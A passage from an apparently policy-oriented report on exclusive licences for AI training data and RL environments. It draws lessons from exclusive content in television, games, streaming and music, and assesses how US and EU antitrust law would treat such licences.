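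Giving one licensee a fuller data feed than others affects its rivals more directly. Mythos reports that Reddit's 2024 share offering documents said licensees get continuous access through its API and a quarterly data transfer. If one licensee got every post immediately and another got only the quarterly transfer, the first would have a preferential licence. Neither Reddit nor its customers have said whether Google and OpenAI receive the same feed.

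Owners can also sell different parts of their output to different developers. The Associated Press provides Google's Gemini with real-time news, and in November 2026 it reportedly agreed to supply Anthropic's Claude with real-time election results, though neither party has confirmed this. The agency's contract with OpenAI reportedly lets it reset the terms if another publisher gets a better deal from OpenAI. This clause could make OpenAI more reluctant to pay other publishers a high price, but it doesn't limit what the agency can sell to OpenAI's competitors.

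### Exclusive RL environments

Sellers of RL environments offer both exclusive and non-exclusive contracts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier developers, newer AI labs and startups that build environments. Two founders independently told them that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. At a non-exclusive price of $1,000 per task, a developer would pay $1 million for 1,000 tasks, or roughly $4 million to $5 million for exclusive use.

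A premium of four to five times suggests that sellers expect roughly four or five sales of a shared environment. If every developer pays $1 million for a shared set, an exclusive price of $4 million to $5 million makes up for three or four lost sales. A seller that expected ten buyers would turn this down, while one that expected only two would accept much less, and a well-informed buyer would probably offer less. Sellers might have more than four or five potential customers, because ten developers that each had a 45% chance of buying would also produce 4.5 sales on average.

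This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Adapting an environment for each new customer costs money, so a seller that turns customers away loses less profit than revenue, and it might accept the premium even if it expected more than five sales. A developer that badly wants to keep a task from its rivals may pay more than the seller would lose, in which case the seller may expect fewer than five. An exclusive environment may also be custom-made, in which case part of the higher price would pay for extra work.

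The premium looks smaller when the cost of computing power is included. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power to train a model on one task. The example below uses an assumed shared price of $1,000 and an exclusive price 4.5 times as high.

| | Shared task | Exclusive task |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the task | $1,000 | $4,500 |
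| Computing power to train on it | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Total cost | $3,400 | $6,900 |
| Tasks bought and used for $1 billion | about 294,000 | about 145,000 |

A developer that insists on exclusivity can train on about half as many tasks for the same money. Exclusivity may be worth paying for on a few tasks that teach a model something rivals can't easily copy, but it is a poor use of money for ordinary coding problems, since rivals can easily find substitutes.

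Two founders are a very small sample, and they have an interest in the prices they quote. Barber and Denain also don't say what share of contracts are exclusive, so their interviews show that developers can buy exclusivity but not how often they do.

Training environments may be harder to replace when they come from companies that own widely used software. Salesforce knows how its software behaves in unusual situations, while a startup building a copy has to work this out from outside. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think such companies often help create environments or tasks, but don't know the details. If one of these partnerships were exclusive, rivals would have to train on an imitation of the software.

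### Exclusivity through ownership

A developer can also try to control data by buying the company that supplies it. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which hired people to write and label training data for Meta and its competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Reuters reported that month that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with Scale, although it had expected to spend about $200 million there that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had begun to do so before Meta's investment.

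After Meta acquired part of Scale, Scale's customers worried that Meta would learn what they were training their models to do. They could take their work to other suppliers, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, and Scale lost some of its most important business without having to refuse anyone. Meta's rivals could still hire the same kinds of experts.

X is harder to replace, because no other company has its users' posts. xAI bought X in March 2025. That June, X changed its developer agreement to forbid others from using its posts or its API to train a foundation or frontier model, though xAI could still use the posts to train Grok. Unlike an exclusive licence, this arrangement has no end date and requires no payment to an outside owner, but X gives up the fees it could charge other developers. For comparison, Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI are worth an estimated $130 million a year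 combined.

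## What exclusive content did to competition in television, music and games

Nobody has yet measured how exclusive data licences affect competition, because such deals are new and mostly secret. Television companies, console makers and music services have competed for exclusive content for much longer. In economists' models of pay television, the company with the most customers usually gets the best rights. However, studies of consoles and streaming services found that exclusivity helped smaller companies more than larger ones.

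### Flat fees and fees per subscriber

Live football was among the most valuable content on British pay television. As Harbord and Ottaviani (2001), in *Contracts and Competition in the Pay-TV Market*, report, the Premier League's live rights cost about £3 million a year before 1992. The satellite company BSkyB then paid £37 million a year, and by 2000 the price had reached £367 million. BSkyB bought sole rights each time, but it resold its premium channels to cable companies and to a smaller rival, ONdigital, for a monthly fee per subscriber. (ONdigital funded the research.)

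To explain why BSkyB resold the channels, Harbord and Ottaviani extended a model from Armstrong's *Competition in the pay-TV market* (1999). In the model, two companies compete for households, and each household subscribes to only one. Company A has the better basic package. A premium programme that is worth the same to every household then comes up for sale.

The table applies their formulas to invented figures. The programme is worth £6 a month, and A serves 60% of households before anyone buys it. Profits are in pounds a month per household in the market, before any flat payments for the rights.

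| Who shows the programme | A's profit | B's profit | Subscription prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.20 | 3.20 | Starting level |
| A only | 9.80 | 1.80 | A's rises by £2, B's falls by £2 |
| B only | 5.00 | 5.00 | B's rises by £2, A's falls by £2 |
| Both, for flat fees | 7.20 | 3.20 | No change |
| Both, with B paying A £6 per subscriber | 13.20 | 3.20 | Both rise by £6 |

Suppose A owns the rights and considers reselling them to B for a flat fee. A would lose £2.60 and B would gain only £1.40, so no fee would leave both better off. Once both have the programme, neither can charge more for it without losing customers to the other, and viewers get the whole benefit.

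A fee per subscriber changes this because it raises B's cost of serving each customer, so B raises its price. A also has less reason to undercut B, since it still collects £6 for each customer who stays with B. Both prices rise by £6, and A makes more than it would by keeping the programme to itself. In this model, A therefore resells the programme if it can charge per subscriber, but keeps it exclusive if it can charge only a flat fee.

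Resale lets every household watch, but it leaves viewers as a group worse off than exclusivity. If only A has the programme, its customers pay £2 more for something worth £6, and B's customers pay £2 less. With resale at £6 per subscriber, everyone pays the programme's full value. BSkyB's actual terms could push prices higher still. It set its wholesale fee at 57% or 59% of its own retail price, so cutting that price would also have reduced what it earned from rivals' customers.

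The programme's owner would also choose to sell exclusively if it charged flat fees and resale were impossible. A would pay up to £4.80 for sole rights, because that is how much better off it would be with the programme than if B had it. B would pay up to £3.20, and selling to both would bring in at most £3.60. Armstrong found that, without resale, owners prefer exclusive sale even when they charge per subscriber.

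The leader wins because the two companies' combined profit is highest when A alone has the programme, at £11.60, compared with £10.00 if B alone has it. Martimort and Pouyet (2024), in *Why Is Exclusivity in Broadcasting Rights Prevalent*, also conclude that giving the rights to the dominant company maximises the industry's profit, though doing so may not be best for society.

Most data licences with known prices cost a flat sum, which in this economic model favours exclusive sale to the leading developer. But the model has only two buyers, and exclusive sale is usually less attractive to an owner with more buyers. An exclusive licensee might also resell the data, if its licence allowed it, and charge rival developers a fee for each of their users. The rivals would then have the data, but people would pay more for every AI model trained on it.

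### Future customers and better content

A company may keep content exclusive even when reselling it would earn more this year. *TV Wars* (Weeds, 2016) first models a single period, in which a television company that owns premium content always supplies its rival for a fee per subscriber. It then adds later periods and a cost to viewers of switching provider. Viewers who join for exclusive content then tend to stay, and under some conditions the company later earns more from them than it gives up in fees from its rival.

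Suppose a company could earn £60 million in fees by reselling its content for one season. If it keeps the content exclusive instead, it gains 400,000 customers, each worth £40 a year in profit. They bring in £16 million in the first year, so exclusivity loses money if they leave when the season ends. If they stay for five years, they bring in £80 million (ignoring interest), which is more than the lost fees.

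How far this applies to AI depends on how easily customers can switch developers. A business that sends each request to whichever model does it best can switch immediately, but one that has built its staff's tools around a single developer's agents may need months. When customers are slow to switch, a developer has more reason to pay for an exclusive licence that brings them in early.

Exclusivity can also improve content. Stennek's *Exclusive Quality* (2007) shows that exclusive distribution may give a content provider more reason to invest in quality, which can force competing distributors to cut their prices. Even viewers who can't watch the content may then be better off. D'Annunzio's *Vertical Integration in the TV Market* finds that banning exclusive provision lowers programme quality and may leave consumers worse off.

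This is a weak defence of exclusive licences for old archives, because a contract signed today can't improve a newspaper's reporting from 1995. It is stronger for RL environments, because a startup might spend far more on removing bugs and loopholes if one developer will pay four or five times the usual price for sole use.

### Exclusive games helped the new consoles

Sony released the PlayStation 2 in October 2000, a year before Microsoft's Xbox and Nintendo's GameCube, and eventually sold almost twice as many consoles as the other two combined. In *Vertical Integration and Exclusivity in Platform and Two-Sided Markets*, Lee (2013) asked how the three companies would have fared in the United States if none could own games or sign exclusive contracts for them.

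Lee used monthly prices and sales for the three consoles and 1,581 games between 2000 and 2005. He estimated how much each game contributed to sales of a console, allowing for people who waited for a lower price, bought more than one console or cared about games more than others did. He then estimated what it cost publishers to adapt a game for another console. He used these estimates to simulate which consoles publishers would have chosen, and which consoles people would have bought, if exclusive deals had been impossible.

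Without exclusivity, console sales would have been 7% higher and game sales 58% higher, and consumers would have gained $1.5 billion. Sony would have been the only console maker to benefit. Publishers earn money on each copy, so they want their games on the console with the most owners. Without games that people couldn't play on a PlayStation, Microsoft and Nintendo would have lost buyers to Sony.

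Lee also simulated a market in which every game ran on all three consoles. PlayStation 2 sales rose by 19%, while Xbox sales fell by 13% and GameCube sales by 8%. Some people had bought a second console for its exclusive games and would no longer have needed one. Individual hit games also mattered more to the newcomers. Losing Halo would have cut Xbox sales by about 5.5%, while losing Grand Theft Auto III would have cut PlayStation 2 sales by only 0.7%.

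The estimated gain to consumers covers only the short run. In a 2007 draft of the study, Lee warned that the gain would mostly disappear if companies stopped making the games they had produced for their own consoles, or if Sony's rivals left the market. Exclusivity limited players' access to games, but it may have kept three companies competing.

These results have little bearing on exclusivity imposed by the market leader. In the 1980s and 1990s, when Nintendo dominated the industry, it required game developers to promise two years of exclusivity to publish on its console. It dropped the practice after a 1992 antitrust investigation. The company behind a dominant chatbot could try something similar with publishers that want readers, by linking only to those that refuse to supply its competitors. An AI developer buying an archive just for training has no such power over the seller.

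A large company can also buy the publisher. Microsoft had been making consoles for two decades when it announced its purchase of Activision Blizzard. *Walled Gardens* (2025) recounts that people then asked whether Microsoft would make series such as Call of Duty exclusive to its own hardware.

### Sports channels owned by cable companies

Regional sports channels show local teams' games, and many American cable companies own one. These channels are expensive. In 2010, distributors paid an average of $2.85 a month per subscriber for Comcast's channel in Philadelphia, compared with about $1 for popular national channels such as Fox News. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when a distributor owns such a channel.

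They combined data on viewing, subscriptions, prices and channel ownership from 2000 to 2010. They treated it as a sign of efficiency when a cable company carried its own channel more widely than the channel's profitability alone would explain, and as a sign of foreclosure when satellite companies were less likely to get a channel that a cable company owned. They then simulated mergers and separations for 26 channels.

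A cable company's ownership of a channel can lower prices by removing a double markup. An independent channel charges the cable company well above what it costs to supply one more household, and the cable company adds its own margin. After a merger, the channel's fee is a transfer within one company, so the company can gain by cutting its price and attracting more subscribers. In the simulations where rules giving rivals access to the channel were enforced, a merger cut cable prices by 1.2%, or $0.67 a month, and increased carriage of the channel by 9.4%.

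Without those rules, the merged company refused to supply its satellite rivals in 4 of the 26 cases. In the other 22, it charged them 18% more on average. Consumers and companies together still gained about $0.38 per household per month compared with no merger, because the savings outweighed the harm from foreclosure. In the four cases where the company refused to supply rivals, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

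Refusals to supply satellite companies tended to occur where the cable company served more than about 85% of the households it could reach. At that share, it lost little in fees by refusing and could hope to win most of the satellite companies' customers. A data owner that also develops AI, but has only a fifth of the market, would usually have more to lose by refusing to license its data.

X is an exception to this pattern. It stopped other developers from training on its posts even though xAI has no such share of the AI market. Perhaps X values future customers more than current licensing fees, as in Weeds's model.

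The study's favourable findings don't apply well to data licences, because a flat licence fee adds nothing to the cost of serving one more user and so creates no double markup for exclusivity to remove. Crawford and colleagues also left out changes in investment, and they acknowledge that widespread mergers might weaken satellite companies more than the estimates imply.

### Films and series on streaming services

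Streaming contracts resemble data licences more closely, because services usually pay studios a flat fee. *Exclusive Contracts in the Video Streaming Market* (Yuan, 2025) examined Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, Hulu and Disney Plus from March 2021 to February 2022. Of the films and series these services got from outside studios, 86.7% were on only one service.

Yuan estimated how each title affected subscriptions and simulated a market in which studios couldn't promise exclusivity. The table shows the effect of allowing exclusive contracts, assuming the supply of titles and the number of services don't change.

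| Group | Effect of exclusive contracts |
|---|---|
| Hulu | +110.1% |
| Netflix | +1.6% |
| Amazon Prime Video | −5.3% |
| Small studios | +8.1% |
| Five largest studios | −5.7% |
| Households | −$24 a year each |

Hulu had little content of its own, so it depended on exclusive titles to attract subscribers, while Netflix already had a large library that nobody else could show. Households lost because they had to pay more, or subscribe to more services, to watch the same titles. Yuan finds that this loss could shrink or even reverse in the long run if higher profits led studios to make more titles and encouraged new services to enter the market. UCLA Anderson Review adds that without exclusivity, the industry might eventually have just a few giants.

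Small studios gain because exclusivity improves their bargaining position. Suppose sole rights to a series would bring one service $10 million in profit and a second service $9 million. If both had the series, each would make $6 million. Yuan estimates that small studios get about 53% of the profit in ordinary bargaining, so a small studio that licensed the series to both services would get about $6.4 million of the combined $12 million. If it offers sole rights, it can threaten to sell them to the second service, so the first must pay at least $9 million.

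One of the five largest studios obtains about 82% in ordinary bargaining. It would choose licensing to both services, which would bring in $9.8 million, over an exclusive deal for $9 million. In Yuan's data, the largest studios were indeed 3.7 percentage points less likely to distribute a title exclusively.

If data owners behave the same way, News Corp is less likely to sell exclusive rights than a specialist publisher or a startup that makes RL environments. A developer might therefore find it easier to get exclusive rights to many small collections than to one famous archive.

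### Why record labels gave up album exclusives

Streaming services competed for exclusive albums in 2016. Kanye West released The Life of Pablo on Tidal, a small service that Jay-Z controlled, about six weeks before it reached Spotify and Apple Music. Apple bought short exclusive periods for Drake's Views and Frank Ocean's Blonde. Within days of Blonde's release that August, reports emerged that Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music Group, had told the company's labels to stop making such deals.

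Universal had a particular grievance because Ocean had just completed his contract with its Def Jam label by delivering a different album, then released Blonde himself a day later. But exclusives were a poor deal for labels in general. Streaming services pay labels a share of revenue based largely on how often people play their songs, so an album available only on Apple Music, which had about 17 million subscribers, earned nothing from Spotify's 40 million paying subscribers. Some fans downloaded pirated copies instead of joining another service.

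The labels' payments worked much like per-subscriber fees, which give an owner a reason to sell widely because it loses income for each rival's customer who goes without its material. A data owner paid a flat sum loses only the flat fee a rival would have paid, however many customers that rival has.

The exclusives also did little to change the market. Beyoncé's Lemonade stayed off Spotify for three years, yet Spotify remained the largest service and Tidal remained small. Both had tens of millions of other songs, and their catalogs mostly overlapped. A developer that lacks one archive but has most of the web is in a position similar to Spotify's.

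### China's order to Tencent Music

In China, Tencent Music held exclusive rights to most of the major labels' music. It was formed in 2016, when Tencent merged its music business with a large competitor, and it sublicensed songs to rivals such as NetEase. In 2018, under pressure from the copyright authority, Tencent and NetEase agreed to share more than 99% of the songs each held exclusively. The rest could still matter, and NetEase lost the songs of Jay Chou, one of the biggest stars in Chinese pop, that same year.

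In July 2021, China's market regulator found that the merger had given Tencent more than 80% of exclusive music resources, and ordered it to end its exclusive licences within 30 days. Tencent could keep exclusive deals with independent musicians for up to three years and exclusive rights to new releases for up to 30 days. The regulator also barred it from demanding, without good reason, better terms than its competitors received, so the order covered preferential licences. The fine was only 500,000 yuan, or about $77,000.

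NetEase then signed licences with several labels whose music it had previously been unable to license. Its music business's reported gross margin rose from 2% in 2021 to about 27% in 2023. Cheaper licences contributed to the rise, as did cost cuts in live streaming. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, launched its own music app in 2022. The order came too late for Xiami, which Alibaba had closed in February 2021.

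Tencent Music kept its lead. Its monthly users fell from 623 million in mid-2021 to 556 million at the end of 2024, but its paying subscribers rose from 66 million to 121 million. Nobody can say how the market would have developed without the order, because other things changed too, including competition from short videos. But ending exclusivity seems to have helped Tencent's rivals without eliminating the lead it had already built.

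The order also didn't require any label to sell to NetEase, which still lacked Jay Chou's songs years later. A ban on exclusive data licences similarly wouldn't require data owners to license to any particular AI developer.

### How far training data resemble films and football

Viewers who want a series that Netflix doesn't have can keep Netflix and add Hulu. The average household in Yuan's data subscribed to 1.7 of the four services, so exclusivity often raised viewers' spending without taking a customer from the rival. People can also use several AI models, which makes foreclosure less likely where the licensed data are specialised.

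But two streaming services with different libraries each offer something the other lacks, whereas one AI model may be slightly better than another at almost everything. If exclusive data gave a model that kind of lead, the danger to rivals would be greater than the history of streaming suggests.

Viewers pay for the film or series itself, and Netflix can't show one it hasn't licensed, however many similar ones it has. A news article is one of billions of texts used to train a model, and a developer without a newspaper's archive can usually train on other text that covers much the same ground. Exclusive training data are therefore less likely than exclusive films to shut out rivals. Retrieval is closer to television, because a chatbot without access to a newspaper's article can't show it, even if it has similar ones.

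Streaming contracts typically last a year, and when one ends, the service has to take the series down. A model, by contrast, keeps what it learned after a training licence ends, so the buyer of a one-year exclusive licence can benefit for more than a year, at least until rivals license the archive too. But developers replace their models often. If the first buyer doesn't renew and its contract forbids further use of the files, it may have to train its next model without them.

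Exclusive data would also do less for newcomers than exclusive games did. Xbox needed exclusives partly because publishers earned more by selling to PlayStation's larger audience. An owner that sells training data for a flat fee earns the same from a small developer as from a large one, if both can pay, so a newcomer can build a collection without exclusive deals. Users know which console has Halo, but they can't easily tell which model trained on a particular archive. A small developer could still benefit from sole rights if the data gave its model an ability that customers noticed, much as exclusive series helped Hulu. Even so, a ban on exclusive data licences would probably hurt newcomers less than a ban on exclusive games would have hurt Microsoft.

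Finally, few collections of data are as hard to replace as live football. A fan who wants to watch Arsenal on Saturday won't accept a different match, and last season's matches are worth little. Even in entertainment, most content is easier to replace. In his 2007 draft, Lee found that most games had no effect on console sales, while certain hits could increase the number of console owners by 10% or more. Exclusive licences for ordinary archives are likely to have little effect too.

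Prices support the same conclusion. Yuan notes that Netflix paid $100 million a year for exclusive rights to the sitcom Friends. That is about twice what OpenAI reportedly pays for its News Corp licence. Part of the gap must come from the exclusivity of Netflix's rights and from doubts about whether AI developers need permission at all. New posts from a large forum may be the closest training data comes to live football, since only the forum can supply them. But outside estimates put Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI together at only about 30% more a year than Netflix paid for Friends.

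## Whether antitrust law would stop an exclusive data licence

A single exclusive licence for a news archive would probably survive an antitrust challenge in the United States and the EU. Courts ask how much of a market an exclusive contract closes to rivals, how long it lasts and what rivals can use instead. Most archives have many substitutes. A challenger would have a better case against a dominant developer that held exclusive licences from most owners of one kind of data.

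Suppose Developer A makes 40% of all sales of frontier models. It pays a newspaper group for the sole right to train on the group's archive for five years. The archive holds about 8 billion tokens, roughly what Sag's figures imply for 170 years of The New York Times. Developer B, which also wanted the archive, challenges the licence in court.

### Exclusive dealing in the United States

Even monopolists may generally sign exclusive contracts. Slawson explains that a court condemns such a contract only if it closes off so much of the market that competition suffers. Developer B could sue under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, or under Section 2, which forbids monopolisation. The Clayton Act's narrower ban on exclusive dealing covers sellers of goods, so it wouldn't apply to a company buying data rights.

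The leading case on how to measure the harm is *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out, arguing that the contract broke antitrust law. The lower courts agreed because they looked only at peninsular Florida, where the contract covered most of the coal anyone would burn. The Supreme Court looked at the whole region whose mines could have supplied the plant. About 700 producers competed there, and the contract took less than 1% of their output, so the Court upheld it despite its length.

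In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the appeals court in Washington said that plaintiffs under Section 1 usually have to show that exclusive contracts close off roughly 40% to 50% of the market, though a smaller share might be enough against a monopolist. Microsoft had got 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America to favour its own browser over Netscape's. People could still download Netscape, but the court held that closing off the cheapest ways of reaching users was enough. Developer B could similarly argue that commissioning new text to replace the archive is possible but would cost much more.

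The Google search case is closer to a dispute over data. Google paid Apple and others to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these contracts had illegally protected its monopoly. He found that they covered about half of all US searches. Slawson explains that each search gives a search engine data it can use to improve later results, so the contracts denied smaller search engines the scale they needed to catch up. An exclusive archive licence keeps data from rivals more directly, but it covers a far smaller part of the data rivals need.

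Five years is long for an exclusive contract. American courts have often tolerated exclusive contracts that either side can end within a year, because rivals can soon compete for the business again. But under *Tampa Electric*, a long contract isn't illegal if it affects little of the market.

Developer A's market share would be a further obstacle to a Section 2 claim, which requires monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was not enough. Courts no longer treat these figures as fixed, but few would call a developer with 40% of sales a monopolist.

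Even if Developer B proved harm, Developer A could argue that the exclusive term made a useful investment worthwhile. That might work if A had paid to digitise forty years of newsprint that nobody else would have scanned. The defence would be weaker if the archive was already digitised and could easily be supplied to other developers.

### What a court could order

The remedies in the search case suggest what Developer B might get if it won. In September 2025, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini chatbot, but let it keep paying for default placement. He later limited default contracts to one year. He also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Search engines such as DuckDuckGo had wanted regular access to Google's index, but Forrester's *The Remedy That Wasn't* reports that they got only one-time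 access.

A similar order against Developer A would end the exclusivity clause but let A keep paying for an ordinary licence. A could probably keep the models it had already trained on the archive, and the newspaper group could still refuse to sell to Developer B.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said Mehta's decision ignored the advantages that Google's search monopoly gives it in generative AI. The ban on exclusive deals for Gemini partly addresses her criticism, but Google keeps the data it has already collected.

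Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State enforcers want Google banned from paying for default placement because otherwise, they say, it can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that it competed on the merits, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. Slawson thinks the ruling is most vulnerable on causation, because Google says its rivals were too weak to have won many users anyway. Developer A could similarly argue that B's model would have been worse even with the archive.

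### How the choice of market decides the result

The share of the market that a licence closes off depends on how a court defines the market. The table uses the 15 trillion tokens that Meta trained Llama 3 on as a stand-in for all training text. The numbers of comparable archives are invented, and all the archives are assumed to be the same size.

| Market the court chooses | What else is in it | Share closed by the licence |
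|---|---|---|
| All text for training | The rest of 15 trillion tokens | 0.05% |
| News archives | 24 similar archives | 4% |
| Archives of financial news | 3 similar archives | 25% |
| This archive alone | Nothing | 100% |

Developer A wins easily in the first two rows and probably in the third. Developer B's best hope is to persuade the court that the archive has no substitute.

Competition authorities often test a proposed market by imagining that one company controls everything in it. If that company could profitably raise the price by about 5%, buyers have too few good alternatives elsewhere, and the proposed market is a real one. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year for a non-exclusive licence to a text archive. A 5% rise would bring in $52.5 million instead of $50 million if all five stayed, but only $42 million if one left. The archive is therefore a market of its own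 only if every developer would pay another $500,000 rather than use other text.

This test assumes that the owner charges everyone the same price, but owners negotiate with each developer separately and can charge more to those that need the archive most. A court could therefore define a narrower market, for example around developers of tools for financial analysts. That would help a specialist company more than a frontier developer, whose model has to do many other things.

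A court could use training experiments as evidence when defining the market. The Norwegian results would support putting all Norwegian newspapers in one market and treating each group as replaceable. Fan and colleagues' results give a court less reason to treat English-language news as a separate market.

The result could change if Developer A signed many contracts. Exclusive licences with 12 of the 25 news archives would close 48% of that market to rivals, which is within the range the *Microsoft* court mentioned. A rival could still choose among the other 13, which would be enough if it needed six archives to train a competitive model, but not if it needed 15. The 48% figure is the same in both cases, so a court would need technical evidence to tell them apart.

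### Treating a licence as a merger

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars a company from acquiring another's assets if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. Developer B wouldn't have to show that A was a monopolist, and the word "may" lets a court act before the harm occurs.

An exclusive licence can count as an acquisition of assets. In 1960, a federal judge in New York applied Section 7 to an exclusive licence that allowed a Columbia Pictures subsidiary to distribute Universal's old films to television, though the government lost the case. Companies must also notify the US authorities of some large exclusive licences before they take effect, as they would a merger. However, a licence limited to AI training is harder to call an acquisition, because the newspaper group remains free to publish, sell and license its archive for everything else.

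Even if the licence were classed as an acquisition, the outcome would still depend on how the market is defined. Slawson notes that the US agencies' 2023 draft merger guidelines presumed harm where a merger would give a company control of at least 50% of an input its rivals need. A single archive would reach 50% only if the market were defined very narrowly.

### Exclusive dealing and refusal to license in the EU

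EU law is stricter on dominant companies. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and the EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%. Developer A has 40%, so its dominance would be open to dispute.

Since *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the Court of Justice has been suspicious of exclusive dealing by dominant companies. In *Intel* (2017), it said that if such a company offers evidence that its conduct couldn't exclude competitors, the Commission must examine how much of the market the arrangement covers and how long it lasts. Developer A would therefore face much the same questions as in the United States.

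Article 101, which covers agreements between companies, applies even when no company is dominant. In *Delimitis*, a 1991 dispute between a brewery and a café owner who had to buy its beer, the Court held that judges should consider the combined effect of all similar contracts in the market. This would help Developer B if several large developers each had a few exclusive archives and newcomers couldn't find enough other archives.

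Developer B might prefer to demand a licence of its own. The Court has allowed such demands only in exceptional circumstances, and most of the leading cases happen to concern information or newspapers:

- In *Magill* (1995), British and Irish broadcasters had refused to license their programme listings to an Irish magazine. Viewers had no weekly guide to all the channels, and nobody could make one without the listings. The Court upheld an order to license them.
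- In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court said that the network had to be indispensable. It wasn't enough that a paper with such a small circulation couldn't afford to build its own.
- In *IMS Health* (2004), a company had divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales, and its customers had come to rely on that division. The Court said that a competitor could demand a licence to use it only if the refusal blocked a new product that customers wanted, had no objective justification and would eliminate all competition in the market concerned.

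Developer B would struggle to meet these conditions. It can train a model without the archive, other developers would still compete, and another general-purpose model is hardly a new product. The broadcasters in *Magill* were also protecting their own magazines, whereas the newspaper group doesn't sell a frontier model.

The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 relaxed the indispensability test for some platforms. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with an Italian app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. The Court held that access need not be indispensable where a dominant company had built its platform for other companies to use as well as for itself. A newspaper archive doesn't obviously fit this description, since its owner built it for readers. A social network that had opened a data feed to outside developers and then closed it might fit better, but only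 if the network was dominant.

American law is even less favourable to a company demanding access. According to Slawson, the judge in *FTC v. Facebook* set three requirements. The two companies must have dealt with each other voluntarily before, the dominant company must sell the same product to similar customers, and it must have given up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to harm competition. Developer B would fail the first requirement because it had never licensed the archive. X could give a commercial reason for banning training on its posts, which is that it wants to keep them for Grok.

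### Lawsuits over access to data

Courts have come closest to stopping an exclusive data licence in a case about a class settlement. In 2008, Google agreed to pay $125 million to settle a suit by authors and publishers over the library books it had scanned. The deal would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected. Many owners were impossible to find, so they could neither object nor license their books to a competitor. The licence was formally non-exclusive, but nobody else could have obtained the same rights.

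Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011, partly because it would have given Google a de facto monopoly over unclaimed books and strengthened its hold on search. He was deciding whether the deal was fair to the absent owners, so he didn't have to find that it broke antitrust law. Google later won the underlying case on fair use, but the ruling didn't give it the right to sell the books.

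PeopleBrowsr, an analytics company, paid Twitter more than $1 million a year for a live feed of every tweet. When Twitter tried to move it to a reseller in 2012, PeopleBrowsr sued, and a San Francisco judge ordered Twitter to keep the feed running while the case continued. The companies settled in April 2013, with PeopleBrowsr keeping direct access until the end of that year. No court decided whether Twitter had to share its data, but the quick temporary order gave PeopleBrowsr another year to adapt.

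In 2020 CoStar, which runs the largest American database of commercial property, sued a smaller competitor, CREXi, for copying its photographs and listings. CREXi countersued, alleging that CoStar used contract terms to stop property brokers from giving their own listings to competitors, and blocked competitors' access to websites it hosted for the brokers. A trial judge threw out these claims, but in June 2025 a federal appeals court revived the main ones, holding that CREXi had plausibly alleged exclusive dealing and monopoly power.

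The appeals court distinguished between a company that refuses to share its own data and one that stops others from sharing theirs. The law gives companies wide freedom to refuse, but Developer A's contract would stop a willing seller from dealing with Developer B. That makes an exclusive licence easier to challenge than X's ban on training. However, CREXi's claims concerned a company it called a monopolist with contracts across a whole industry, while Developer A would have one contract for one archive.

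xAI's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI involves data that AI companies get from their users. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. In its complaint, xAI (2025) alleged that the arrangement was exclusive and that OpenAI had at least 80% of the market for AI chatbots, while its own chatbot, Grok, had only a few percent. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* describes the arrangement as giving ChatGPT exclusive access to what people ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant. On xAI's theory, competitors lose both the users and the prompts that could improve their models.

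This resembles the harm in the Google search case, but prompts may matter less to AI models than searches do to search engines. Zheng (2025), in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, writes that user data help improve AI models but are not the main source of gains in quality. According to JURIST, xAI must also show that its losses came from reduced competition, not ordinary business rivalry. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, reports that Apple and OpenAI said the arrangement was never exclusive.

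In September 2026, xAI (by then SpaceXAI) and X dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). The court has since refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement with Apple, finding it irrelevant to the remaining claims (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). A ruling against OpenAI could help Developer B by establishing that exclusive access to data can harm competition between AI companies, but Developer B would still have to prove that its archive mattered as much as the data in this case.

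### Google's crawler and the claim of tying

Google can get better terms for data than its competitors without signing an exclusive contract, because publishers depend on its search engine. In *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google makes publishers let it use their pages for AI if they want to appear in search results.

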